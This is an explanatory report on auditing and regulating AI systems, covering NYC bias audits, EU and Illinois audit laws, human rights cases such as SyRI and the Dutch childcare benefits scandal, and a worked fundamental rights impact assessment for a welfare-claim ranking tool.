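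The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the data and methods, the independence of the auditors and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but it had largely used neither.

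Nobody has proved the 17 potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The 32 companies were not a random sample, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as having published audits. They were therefore among the employers making some visible effort to comply. The review shows that even published audits may be defective, and that the department was bad at noticing defects. It does not estimate how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

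The two investigations disagree about the department's powers. *Null Compliance* says that enforcement depends on complaints because the law doesn't empower the department to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, since the department itself blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints.

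The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, to consult the technology office and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. The main gap therefore remains, because the department still will not notice an employer that publishes nothing unless somebody complains.

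### What New York has done since

The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division for data-driven investigations. Levine's early priorities include automated decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and the law firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws at the time of a council hearing on AI in October 2026. It is not yet clear whether this will lead to more and better bias audits.

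New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a further study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The council is also considering Introduction 2602, a bill that would require third parties to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this could amount to requiring prior approval, even for low-risk software. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, proposes risk-based assessment and documentation instead, and wants standards in place before enforcement begins.

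Experience with bias audits supports the demand for standards, because a validator needs something definite to check. It also counts against letting companies assess their own risk. Under the 2021 law, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so nobody can tell how many should have had an audit.

Connecticut will not require bias audits, but from October 2027 employers there will have to notify people when an automated tool is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, point out that courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. An employer that tests its tool and fixes the problems it finds could therefore benefit in such a case. This gives employers a better reason to test than New York's law does, but applicants may never see the results.

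### Audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

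Audits under the Act cover much more than a New York bias audit, which makes the criterion less precise. An auditor can recalculate an impact ratio but cannot calculate whether a platform's measures against a risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. Two competent auditors could reach different opinions on the same evidence. Article 37 also allows an audit to be incomplete, but the report must explain why the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion on it. Readers should check these explanations before relying on the overall result.

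The independence rules are stricter than New York's. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. However, the company still pays for the audit, and the auditor can earn much more by selling the company unrelated services.

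### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois has extended compulsory audits to the developers of the most capable AI models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026), which compares the shift from self-reporting to outside verification with the Digital Services Act. California and New York State have similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

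According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and governs itself internally. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, it must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit covers the developer's internal controls, and that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

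The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This is mainly outside-the-box access. It is less clear whether an auditor could insist on testing the model or examining its weights if the developer argued that its documents were enough to judge compliance. Carahsoft, a software distributor, reports that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

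Law firms describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes it as an assessment of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and DLA Piper (2026) describe an audit limited to the provisions on the developer's framework. On the narrower reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported every safety incident on time, unless the framework covers that.

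On either reading, the developer writes much of the criterion it is audited against. A company that promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release will find it harder to pass than one that promises to do so "where appropriate". An auditor can confirm that a company did what it promised without establishing that the promise was good enough. The auditor must also decide whether the company "substantially" complied. If a developer promised tests before 20 releases and ran them before 19, the answer might depend on which release it missed. Because the framework concerns catastrophic risks, a developer could pass every audit while other companies use its model to discriminate against job applicants.

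The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these barely exist for frontier AI. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024, and auditors have until 2028 to develop some. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide, using four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

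Grading audits would help readers distinguish a two-week document review from a year of testing with full access, which might both otherwise be called "independently audited". Someone would still have to be given the power to decide which level of audit a company needs. Without a legal minimum, a developer could choose the lowest level and still advertise the audit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

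In all three systems, the company under audit hires the auditor.

| | New York City, hiring tools | EU, large platforms | Illinois, frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity | Duties under the Digital Services Act | Mainly the developer's framework and whether it follows it |
| Pass mark | None | A positive opinion on compliance | Substantial compliance |
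| Who hires and pays | The employer | The platform | The developer |
| Main independence rule | No financial stake in the employer or the result | Limits on related services, length of service and fees | No financial interest in the developer |
| Who receives the report | The public gets a summary, if the employer posts it | EU and national regulators, and the public | State authorities and the public, with redactions |

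A ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the company but doesn't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. If an auditor charges $200,000 a year and expects a satisfied client to stay for five years, a harsh first report could cost it $800,000 in later fees. Even an honest auditor may therefore resolve doubtful points in the client's favour.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that this is a serious problem. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported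 more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

None of the three laws on AI audits assigns auditors in this way. New York could probably do so for bias audits, since many firms can calculate an impact ratio and a second auditor can repeat the calculation from the same records. Assigning auditors to frontier developers would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise and some of them also want to work with the developers on research or paid testing. Financial auditing in the United States offers a partial alternative, in which companies still pay their auditors but a public board sets common standards and federal law restricts conflicts of interest.

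Repeating some audits would be the easiest of these changes, because it doesn't require a new way of paying for audits. The Comptroller's staff did something similar when they reviewed the 32 companies again, and they didn't need access to the tools to find potential violations that the city had missed.

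## What human rights law asks of an AI system and its operators

An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can determine whether the developer kept its promises, but not whether its systems respect the rights of the people they affect. That requires a criterion the developer did not write. Human rights law provides one, though governments negotiated most of it with other governments in mind, long before banks used software to score loan applications.

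### Three senses of "aligned with human rights"

People use the phrase for three different things, and each has its own test.

| What is aligned | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The use of a system and its effects | Does the system interfere with anyone's rights, and if so, can the operator justify this in law? | Harm that nobody has recorded |
| The operator's process, called human rights due diligence | Can the operator show how it looked for harm, what it changed, whether the change worked and what it did for the people harmed? | Harm that a careful operator failed to foresee |
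| A model's own answers | Do its answers to questions about rights match those of human rights experts? | Everything the operator does with the model |

The warehouse company could pass the second and third tests and still breach Mr Haddad's rights, because a breach depends on what happened to him. Its model might answer every question about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights correctly, and its process for finding harm might be thorough, but the system could still reject applicants for being over 50. A good process makes such harm less likely and leaves records that can help prove it.

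One well-known attempt to align a model's answers with human rights is the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Anthropic based several of the constitution's principles on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One was to prefer the response that most opposes torture, slavery and cruelty. During training, the model used such principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then to judge which of two answers was better. Anthropic used the results to train it further. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer document that explains how Claude should act and why.

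Short principles are easy to apply to torture, but they don't help much when two people's rights conflict. In a later experiment on harder cases, researchers gave eleven language models 1,152 invented scenarios, in eight languages, in which somebody limits a right in the Universal Declaration. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They also accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and changing the prompt could shift their answers.

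The law allows limits on many rights, so a model that accepts a limit isn't necessarily wrong, and these results are not error rates. The differences between languages are harder to defend, since a person's rights do not depend on the language of the question. A developer that wants to test its model should ask each question in several languages and have human rights lawyers decide beforehand which limits are acceptable.

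### Who owes what

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. A state must respect rights in what its own agencies do, for example when a welfare office looks for fraud. It must also protect people from abuse by others, which includes passing and enforcing laws for banks and employers.

Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. This responsibility applies even where local law requires less, but the Principles are not legally binding. Due diligence under the Principles means assessing the company's actual and possible effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking whether those actions worked, and communicating what the company has done.

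What a company should do about harm depends on its part in it. Suppose that Ms Moreau's bank uses a scoring system that unfairly refuses women:

- The bank causes the harm. It should stop, and provide a remedy to the women it refused.
- The scoring company saw the problem in its own tests and sold the system anyway, so it contributes to the harm. It should end its contribution, press the bank to change and help to provide the remedy.
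- A cloud company rents out the servers and knows nothing of the problem. Its services may still link it to the harm, in which case it should use any influence it has, but the Principles don't expect it to provide the remedy.

Domestic law binds both companies and public bodies, and it is usually the law an affected person can enforce. Ms Moreau can sue her bank in a national court under data protection or discrimination law. She can't take the bank to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears individual complaints only against states. If national law and the courts fail to protect her, she may have a case against the state.

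### Rights that may be limited and rights that may not

Some rights are absolute, which means that no aim can justify a state in violating them. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) gives this status to its bans on torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, and slavery. If police used an AI system to work out how long to deprive a prisoner of sleep to make him confess, they could not defend this by showing that the confession prevented an attack.

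Most rights that AI systems commonly affect are not absolute. States may limit privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly if the limit passes a proportionality test. Under the right to freedom from discrimination, the operator must give an objective justification for treating people differently, and courts almost never accept one for some grounds, such as race.

### Proportionality in the SyRI case

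SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. It linked the records of different agencies and produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. Several civil society groups sued the state. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), tested the law behind SyRI against Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life. The test has five steps:

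1. **Does the measure interfere with the right?** Both sides agreed that it did.
2. **Does it have a clear enough basis in law?** People must be able to find the law and foresee how it applies to them. The court left this open, because the legislation failed anyway.
3. **Does it pursue a legitimate aim?** Nobody disputed that fighting fraud serves the country's economic well-being.
4. **Is there a pressing social need?** The court accepted that there was. The state had cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.
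5. **Does it strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion?** The court found that it did not.

At the fourth step, the claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would work better. The court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective, and that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks would make it unnecessary. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* finds the court's acceptance of a pressing need somewhat disappointing, though consistent with the leeway the ECHR gives national authorities.

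SyRI failed the fifth step in large part because of secrecy. The state described a simple model that gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. If that description was accurate, the model was interpretable, much like a lender's points card. But the state refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

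This refusal counted against the state in three ways. First, the court could not verify that the model was as simple as the state claimed, or that anyone had properly validated the indicators. Second, people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, especially as the law did not require anyone to tell them about it. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. Third, no one could check whether SyRI was associating fraud with poverty or a migrant background, a real risk given that the state had used it only in "problem" districts.

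The claimants could therefore succeed without proving that SyRI discriminated, because the law provided too few safeguards against that risk and no way to verify whether the state had dealt with it. This helps people who challenge a secret system, because they seldom have the evidence to prove discrimination.

The court objected to the lack of insight into the model without "further legal safeguards to compensate", but it did not rule out all secrecy. An independent review before each project could have been such a safeguard. Instead, each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed the project as a whole, even though the law allowed 17 categories of data and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" they left out. The body that advised on projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried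 out only one data protection assessment, for the whole law and before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it had not assessed each of the handful of projects separately.

The court ruled that the SyRI provisions were not binding, and the government did not appeal. The claimants still did not get the model, because the court held that its ruling created no duty to disclose it to them. The court also did not order the state to destroy the data. A welfare office that wants to keep its indicators secret would be much safer legally if it showed them to an independent reviewer with the power to stop the project, and told the people it had flagged.

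### The childcare benefits scandal

The SyRI court did not need to find that the system had harmed any particular person. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different system, the tax administration harmed tens of thousands of parents before the government admitted it.

The administration paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. For years it took an all-or-nothing approach, so a parent who received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. From 2013 it also selected applications for checking with a risk model that learned from past cases and used, among other indicators, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked these applications were not told why the model had given someone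 a high score.

| Right | What happened | What a remedy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's risk score | An end to the indicator, and a search for the people it had affected |
| Data protection | The administration kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted | Deletion, and a penalty from the regulator |
| Property | Parents had to repay money to which they were entitled | Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation |
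| Fair hearing and effective remedy | Parents could not see complete files, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019 | Full files and a new decision by someone who could depart from the old rule |
| Family life | Debts put families under severe strain, and some parents lost their homes | Help with housing, debts and the children's education, since money alone could not restore the lost years |

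The algorithm was only part of the cause. It influenced whom officials checked, but the debts were ruinously large because of how officials and courts interpreted the law. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients. With a perfectly fair risk model, the administration would still have demanded the same sums, but spread the demands more evenly.

The right to an effective remedy, in Article 13 of the ECHR and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, entitles people to take a complaint to a body that can examine it and put things right. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could appeal throughout, but for years their appeals achieved little because the courts accepted the rule that was causing the harm. An appeal is an effective remedy only if whoever hears it can question the rule as well as its application.

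The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, with more for those who could show greater losses, and it cancelled debts. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The fixed sum let the government pay people before working out their exact losses, though it overpaid some. Assessing the larger losses has taken years, partly because officials had to reconstruct old decisions from poor records. Keeping good records is therefore part of providing a remedy, as well as necessary for an audit.

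### What the Framework Convention would require

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Under this Framework Convention, each party must make sure that AI systems are used consistently with its human rights obligations. The more specific duties include these:

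- **Remedies.** The party must ensure that someone documents systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people receive enough information, where appropriate, to contest a decision and even the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to an authority.
- **Risk management.** The party must have measures to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, these include consulting the people whose rights are at stake and testing the system before first use.
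- **Bans.** The party must assess whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need a moratorium or ban.
- **Oversight.** The party must set up a supervisory body that is independent and has the powers, expertise and resources for the job.

The treaty's rule on information can be tested, which makes it a more useful standard than many that mention "explainability", a term the treaty doesn't use. An explanation is inadequate, however detailed, if the people who receive it can't find its mistakes or object to them.

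The duties are weaker for companies than for public authorities. A party must apply the Convention to its authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it need only "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, and it can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, so Ms Moreau could not bring a case under the treaty before an international court.

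The Convention is not yet in force. The Dutch treaty database entry, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since those conditions were met. If they were met on 10 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

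### Gaps in protection in the United Kingdom

The UK has signed the Convention but has no general AI law. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's joint committee on human rights published the results of a year-long inquiry into whether existing law is enough. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it is not, for these main reasons:

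- The law mostly applies when somebody deploys a system, so it burdens the users of AI more than its designers.
- Regulators can't test systems before release or block the dangerous ones. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily.
- Rules for particular sectors and harms leave gaps between them, and people often can't tell where to complain.
- People lack the information and the procedures they need to challenge decisions, which endangers the right to an effective remedy.

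The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also found that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A small employer that rents a screening tool may therefore be liable for a bias that only the vendor could have found.

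At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The committee wants a single statutory body that can impose sanctions, and a new law that would ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others and impose due diligence on both developers and deployers. It also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions, because having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

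Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the government had two months to respond to 20 recommendations, including a ban on inferring people's emotions.

### Objections to using human rights as a standard

Human rights treaties bind states, but states have to protect people from companies, and they do so through laws that companies must obey. When Ms Moreau's bank breaks data protection law, it breaks a law that exists partly to protect a human right. Some critics object that it makes no sense to ask whether a company's model complies with human rights, because these bind only states. The objection has more force where the state has passed no law to protect the right in question. Ms Moreau could then cite the Guiding Principles but could not enforce them in court, which is why the gaps that the UK committee found matter so much.

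Courts make human rights standards more concrete with each case, but engineers may still find them too vague to build into a system. No formula converts "fair balance" into a number, and the Dutch legislators struck the wrong balance in the SyRI law even though they had considered Article 8 when drafting it. After the SyRI judgment, though, a team building a similar system has a fairly specific list of tasks: limit the data to what the project needs, record why each indicator is valid, notify the people it flags and get an independent review before starting. Engineers already work with vague legal terms such as "reasonable care". They can't, however, be certain in advance that they have done enough to satisfy human rights law.

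Rights also conflict. An employer should keep Mr Haddad's application and the log of his rejection so that he can challenge it, but deleting them would better protect his privacy. Human rights lawyers treat such conflicts as normal and use proportionality to deal with them. Here the employer could allow access to the records only for complaints and audits, and delete them once the time limit for a claim has passed. Other conflicts are harder to resolve, and careful courts may decide them differently. The operator can at least record which right it limited and why, so that a court can review its reasoning.

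### Uses that no explanation or audit can justify

Some uses of AI are unlawful even if the operator explains every result and passes every audit. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

Suppose a police force uses AI to develop a points card from old case files. A person gets three points for being a man under 25, two for having a father in prison and two for living in a certain district. Officers regularly visit anyone with six points or more. The force publishes the card, logs every score and sends each person a clear letter. Independent auditors confirm that officers apply the card correctly and that 60 of every 100 people it flags later commit an offence, which would be unusually accurate.

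A 19-year-old with seven points can understand his letter perfectly but can't use it to clear himself, because every fact in it is true and nobody claims that he has done anything. The 40 who will never offend are in the same position, and the card doesn't distinguish them from the other 60. The AI Act's recitals base the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. A more accurate card or a better letter would not solve this problem.

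The police might reply that the visits prevent serious crimes, and that a court should weigh this benefit case by case, as it would for most limits on rights. With a ban, legislators have done the weighing once for everyone. This gives up some possible benefits, but it means each flagged teenager doesn't have to bring a case like the one against SyRI.

The ban does not cover systems that help officers assess a person's involvement in a crime when they already have objective, verifiable facts linking the person to it. The word "solely" also leaves room for evasion. A force that added previous convictions to its card could argue that it no longer relied on profiling alone, and a court would have to decide whether the addition made any real difference to whom the officers visit.

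## How a rights impact assessment is carried out

A rights impact assessment is a written procedure for working out whom a planned use of AI could harm, how badly, and whether to go ahead. A welfare office that plans to rank claims for investigation, for example, has to answer these questions beforehand. Legislators have banned predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, but they leave most other uses of AI to the judgement of the organisation that wants them. From December 2027, the AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

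### What Article 27 requires

The duty in *Article 27* of the Act covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies to these deployers:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, other than to detect financial fraud
- anyone who uses AI to assess risks or set prices in life and health insurance

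Ms Moreau's bank will therefore have to assess its scoring system. Although hiring is a high-risk use, the warehouse company that rejected Mr Haddad will not have to assess its screening tool. A city council that used the same tool would have to. In each case, Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to fundamental rights, but the provider doesn't know the applicants or the recruiters.

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, and the assessment must cover six things:

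1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how human oversight will work
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's own assessment. It must update the information when circumstances change. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template, as Mishcon's *Article 27* sets out. The deployer does not have to wait for the authority's approval.

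The list leaves out whether the deployer needs the system. A welfare office could fully describe its process, the claimants and the risks without explaining why it doesn't just remind claimants to report changes in income. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU's institutions, outlines an assessment that covers this in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last step is to ask whether the interference with rights is necessary and whether the benefits justify the risks, including when compared with ways of reaching the same goal without AI.

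### The draft template

Deployers will have to use a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office is still writing. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a draft came out on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to test it on one of their own systems had until 4 December to apply. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

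ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to do the assessment. The Commission has since opened a consultation and published a draft explanatory notice that covers, among other things, who must do an assessment and when.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments also changed how a FRIA relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. The old wording required the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA, but it was unclear what that meant in practice. Deployers may now copy relevant parts of the DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them, and the template must allow for this. This saves work, but a FRIA full of cross-references is hard to judge without the DPIA, so an authority that receives one should ask for the DPIA too.

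### How it compares with other assessments

A DPIA and a FRIA overlap a good deal, but they have different triggers and consequences. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined 64-page form, starts with a single description of the project and the AI system. The questions about whether each assessment is needed come after that.

A third approach is HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment), which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, which helps decide how much further work a system needs; engagement with the people affected; an assessment of the risks; and a plan to reduce them.

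| | FRIA | DPIA | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | From December 2027, for certain deployers | Since 2018, for anyone whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | No |
| What it examines | Harm to people and groups from a high-risk AI system | Risks from the use of personal data, and whether that use is necessary and proportionate | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
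| Affected people | The deployer "could" involve them | The organisation seeks their views "where appropriate" | Engaging them is one of the four parts |
| If a high risk remains | The deployer reports its results | The organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts | The plan gives priority to avoiding harm over compensating for it |

The last row of the table matters most in practice. An organisation that can't reduce a high risk to people's data has to stop and consult the authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to reply and can forbid the processing, whereas a deployer that finds a high risk to the right to social assistance only has to report it.

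*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is designed for Article 27 and especially for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It warns against turning the FRIA into a checklist and says the assessment should "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". The guide isn't binding, but a deployer could use it to think the problem through before filling in the official template.

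### An assessment of a tool that ranks welfare claims

Suppose a city's welfare office pays housing benefit on 20,000 claims. It investigates a claim only when a caseworker notices something wrong, and it suspends payment during the investigation, for six weeks on average. The office now wants a tool that ranks all claims by their likelihood of overpayment, so that staff can also investigate the top 1,000 each year. These figures are invented.

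In a test on last year's files, 150 of the top 1,000 claims contained an overpayment and 850 were correct. The tool picked out 9% of single parents with correct claims, compared with 3.6% of other people with correct claims.

The tool most obviously affects the claimants at the top of the list, but it also affects their children, who depend on the same money. People who speak the language poorly may struggle to answer an investigator's questions. Some people who are entitled to benefits may not apply if they hear about the tool, and the office has no records of them.

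The severity of a harm to people's rights depends on how grave it is for each person (scale), how many people suffer it (scope) and how far it can be undone. Based on past investigations, the office expects that about 85 of the 850 households with correct claims would fall behind on their rent and four would lose their homes.

| Right | Harm | Scale | Scope per year | Can the office undo it? | Likelihood |
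|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Six weeks without benefit despite a correct claim | Grave | 850 households | It can repay the money but rarely restore a lost home | Almost certain |
| Non-discrimination | Single parents with correct claims are investigated 2.5 times as often as others | Serious | About 260 single parents | Hardly | Almost certain |
| Privacy | Investigators read bank statements and visit homes | Serious | 1,000 households | No | Certain |
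| Rights of the child | Children go without necessities | Grave | Unknown | Often not | Likely |
| Effective remedy | Claimants can't challenge the tool's choice because they don't know about it | Serious | 1,000 households | Only if the office keeps records | Likely |

The "unknown" is a useful result because it shows that the office has never counted the children in the households it investigates. The office should count them before it decides.

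**Measures.** The office plans four changes:

- It will keep paying until a caseworker has found an error and the claimant has had a chance to reply.
- It will remove one input, the number of changes in working hours, which mostly picked out parents who work shifts.
- It will tell people that a tool selected their claim and which facts counted, and let a caseworker outside the investigation team cancel the investigation.
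- If a claim proves correct, it will leave that person off the list for two years unless it receives new information.

The first change prevents most of the gravest harm without altering the model. Suspending payment was perhaps defensible when a caseworker had seen something wrong, but it's much harder to defend when 85% of the people selected have done nothing wrong. The second change, removing that input, reduces the number of overpayments the tool finds from 150 to 130. The tool then selects 5% of single parents with correct claims and 4.4% of others.

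**Remaining risk.** About 870 people with correct claims would still face an intrusive investigation each year. Single parents would still be slightly more likely to be among them, and the office can't tell how many people the tool would deter from claiming.

**Decision.** The office has to compare the tool with the alternatives. If 4% of all claims contain an overpayment, investigating 1,000 at random would find about 40. Reminders to report new income might prevent more overpayments than the tool finds, without investigating anyone, so the office should try them first. If reminders prevent few overpayments, it could reasonably run the tool for six months, with limits set in advance. For example, it could stop if fewer than 10% of investigations find an overpayment, or if single parents with correct claims are selected more than 1.5 times as often as others. The assessment must come before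 this trial because the trial affects real claimants.

If national law requires the office to suspend payments during every investigation, the office cannot make the first change and should not use the tool. Using it would deprive about 870 households of their benefit for six weeks so that the office could find 130 overpayments.

### What a risk score can hide

Many organisations would put numbers in the table. Suppose the office rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and treats any result up to 4 as a low risk that needs no further measures. Before the changes, losing a home clearly has a severity of 4. Its likelihood depends on what the office counts:

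- For each claimant, the chance is 4 in 20,000, or 0.02%. That is very unlikely, so the office enters 1. The score is 4 × 1 = 4, a low risk.
- The chance that at least one household loses its home during the year is about 98%. That is almost certain, so the office enters 4. The score is 4 × 4 = 16, the highest possible.

Both calculations use the same facts. To choose between them, someone has to judge whether to accept a harm that is unlikely for each claimant but almost certain to happen to somebody. An official who reads only "4, low risk" can't tell that anyone made this judgement.

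Averaging scores across rights can hide a serious risk. If the risk to people's homes scores 16 and another risk scores 4, the average is 10. If the office then adds three rights that the tool hardly affects, each scoring 2, the average falls to 5.2, and the tool looks safer only because the list is longer. Strong protection of claimants' data does not make up for the loss of a home, and a court would not treat it as if it did.

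*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, without numeric scores or averages. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority released a free tool for deployers in October 2026 that also rates each affected right, using four risk indicators. A rating of "low" is no more informative than a 4 unless the office records why it chose that level and what it counted.

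Numbers are still useful for stating facts. The office needs to know that four households may lose their homes, and should give that figure to whoever makes the decision.

### What providers and deployers assess at present

FRA studied how organisations were assessing such systems before the duty applied. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers carried out 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Twenty-six were with providers, deployers or organisations that were both, and 12 were with independent experts and others who knew the systems. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

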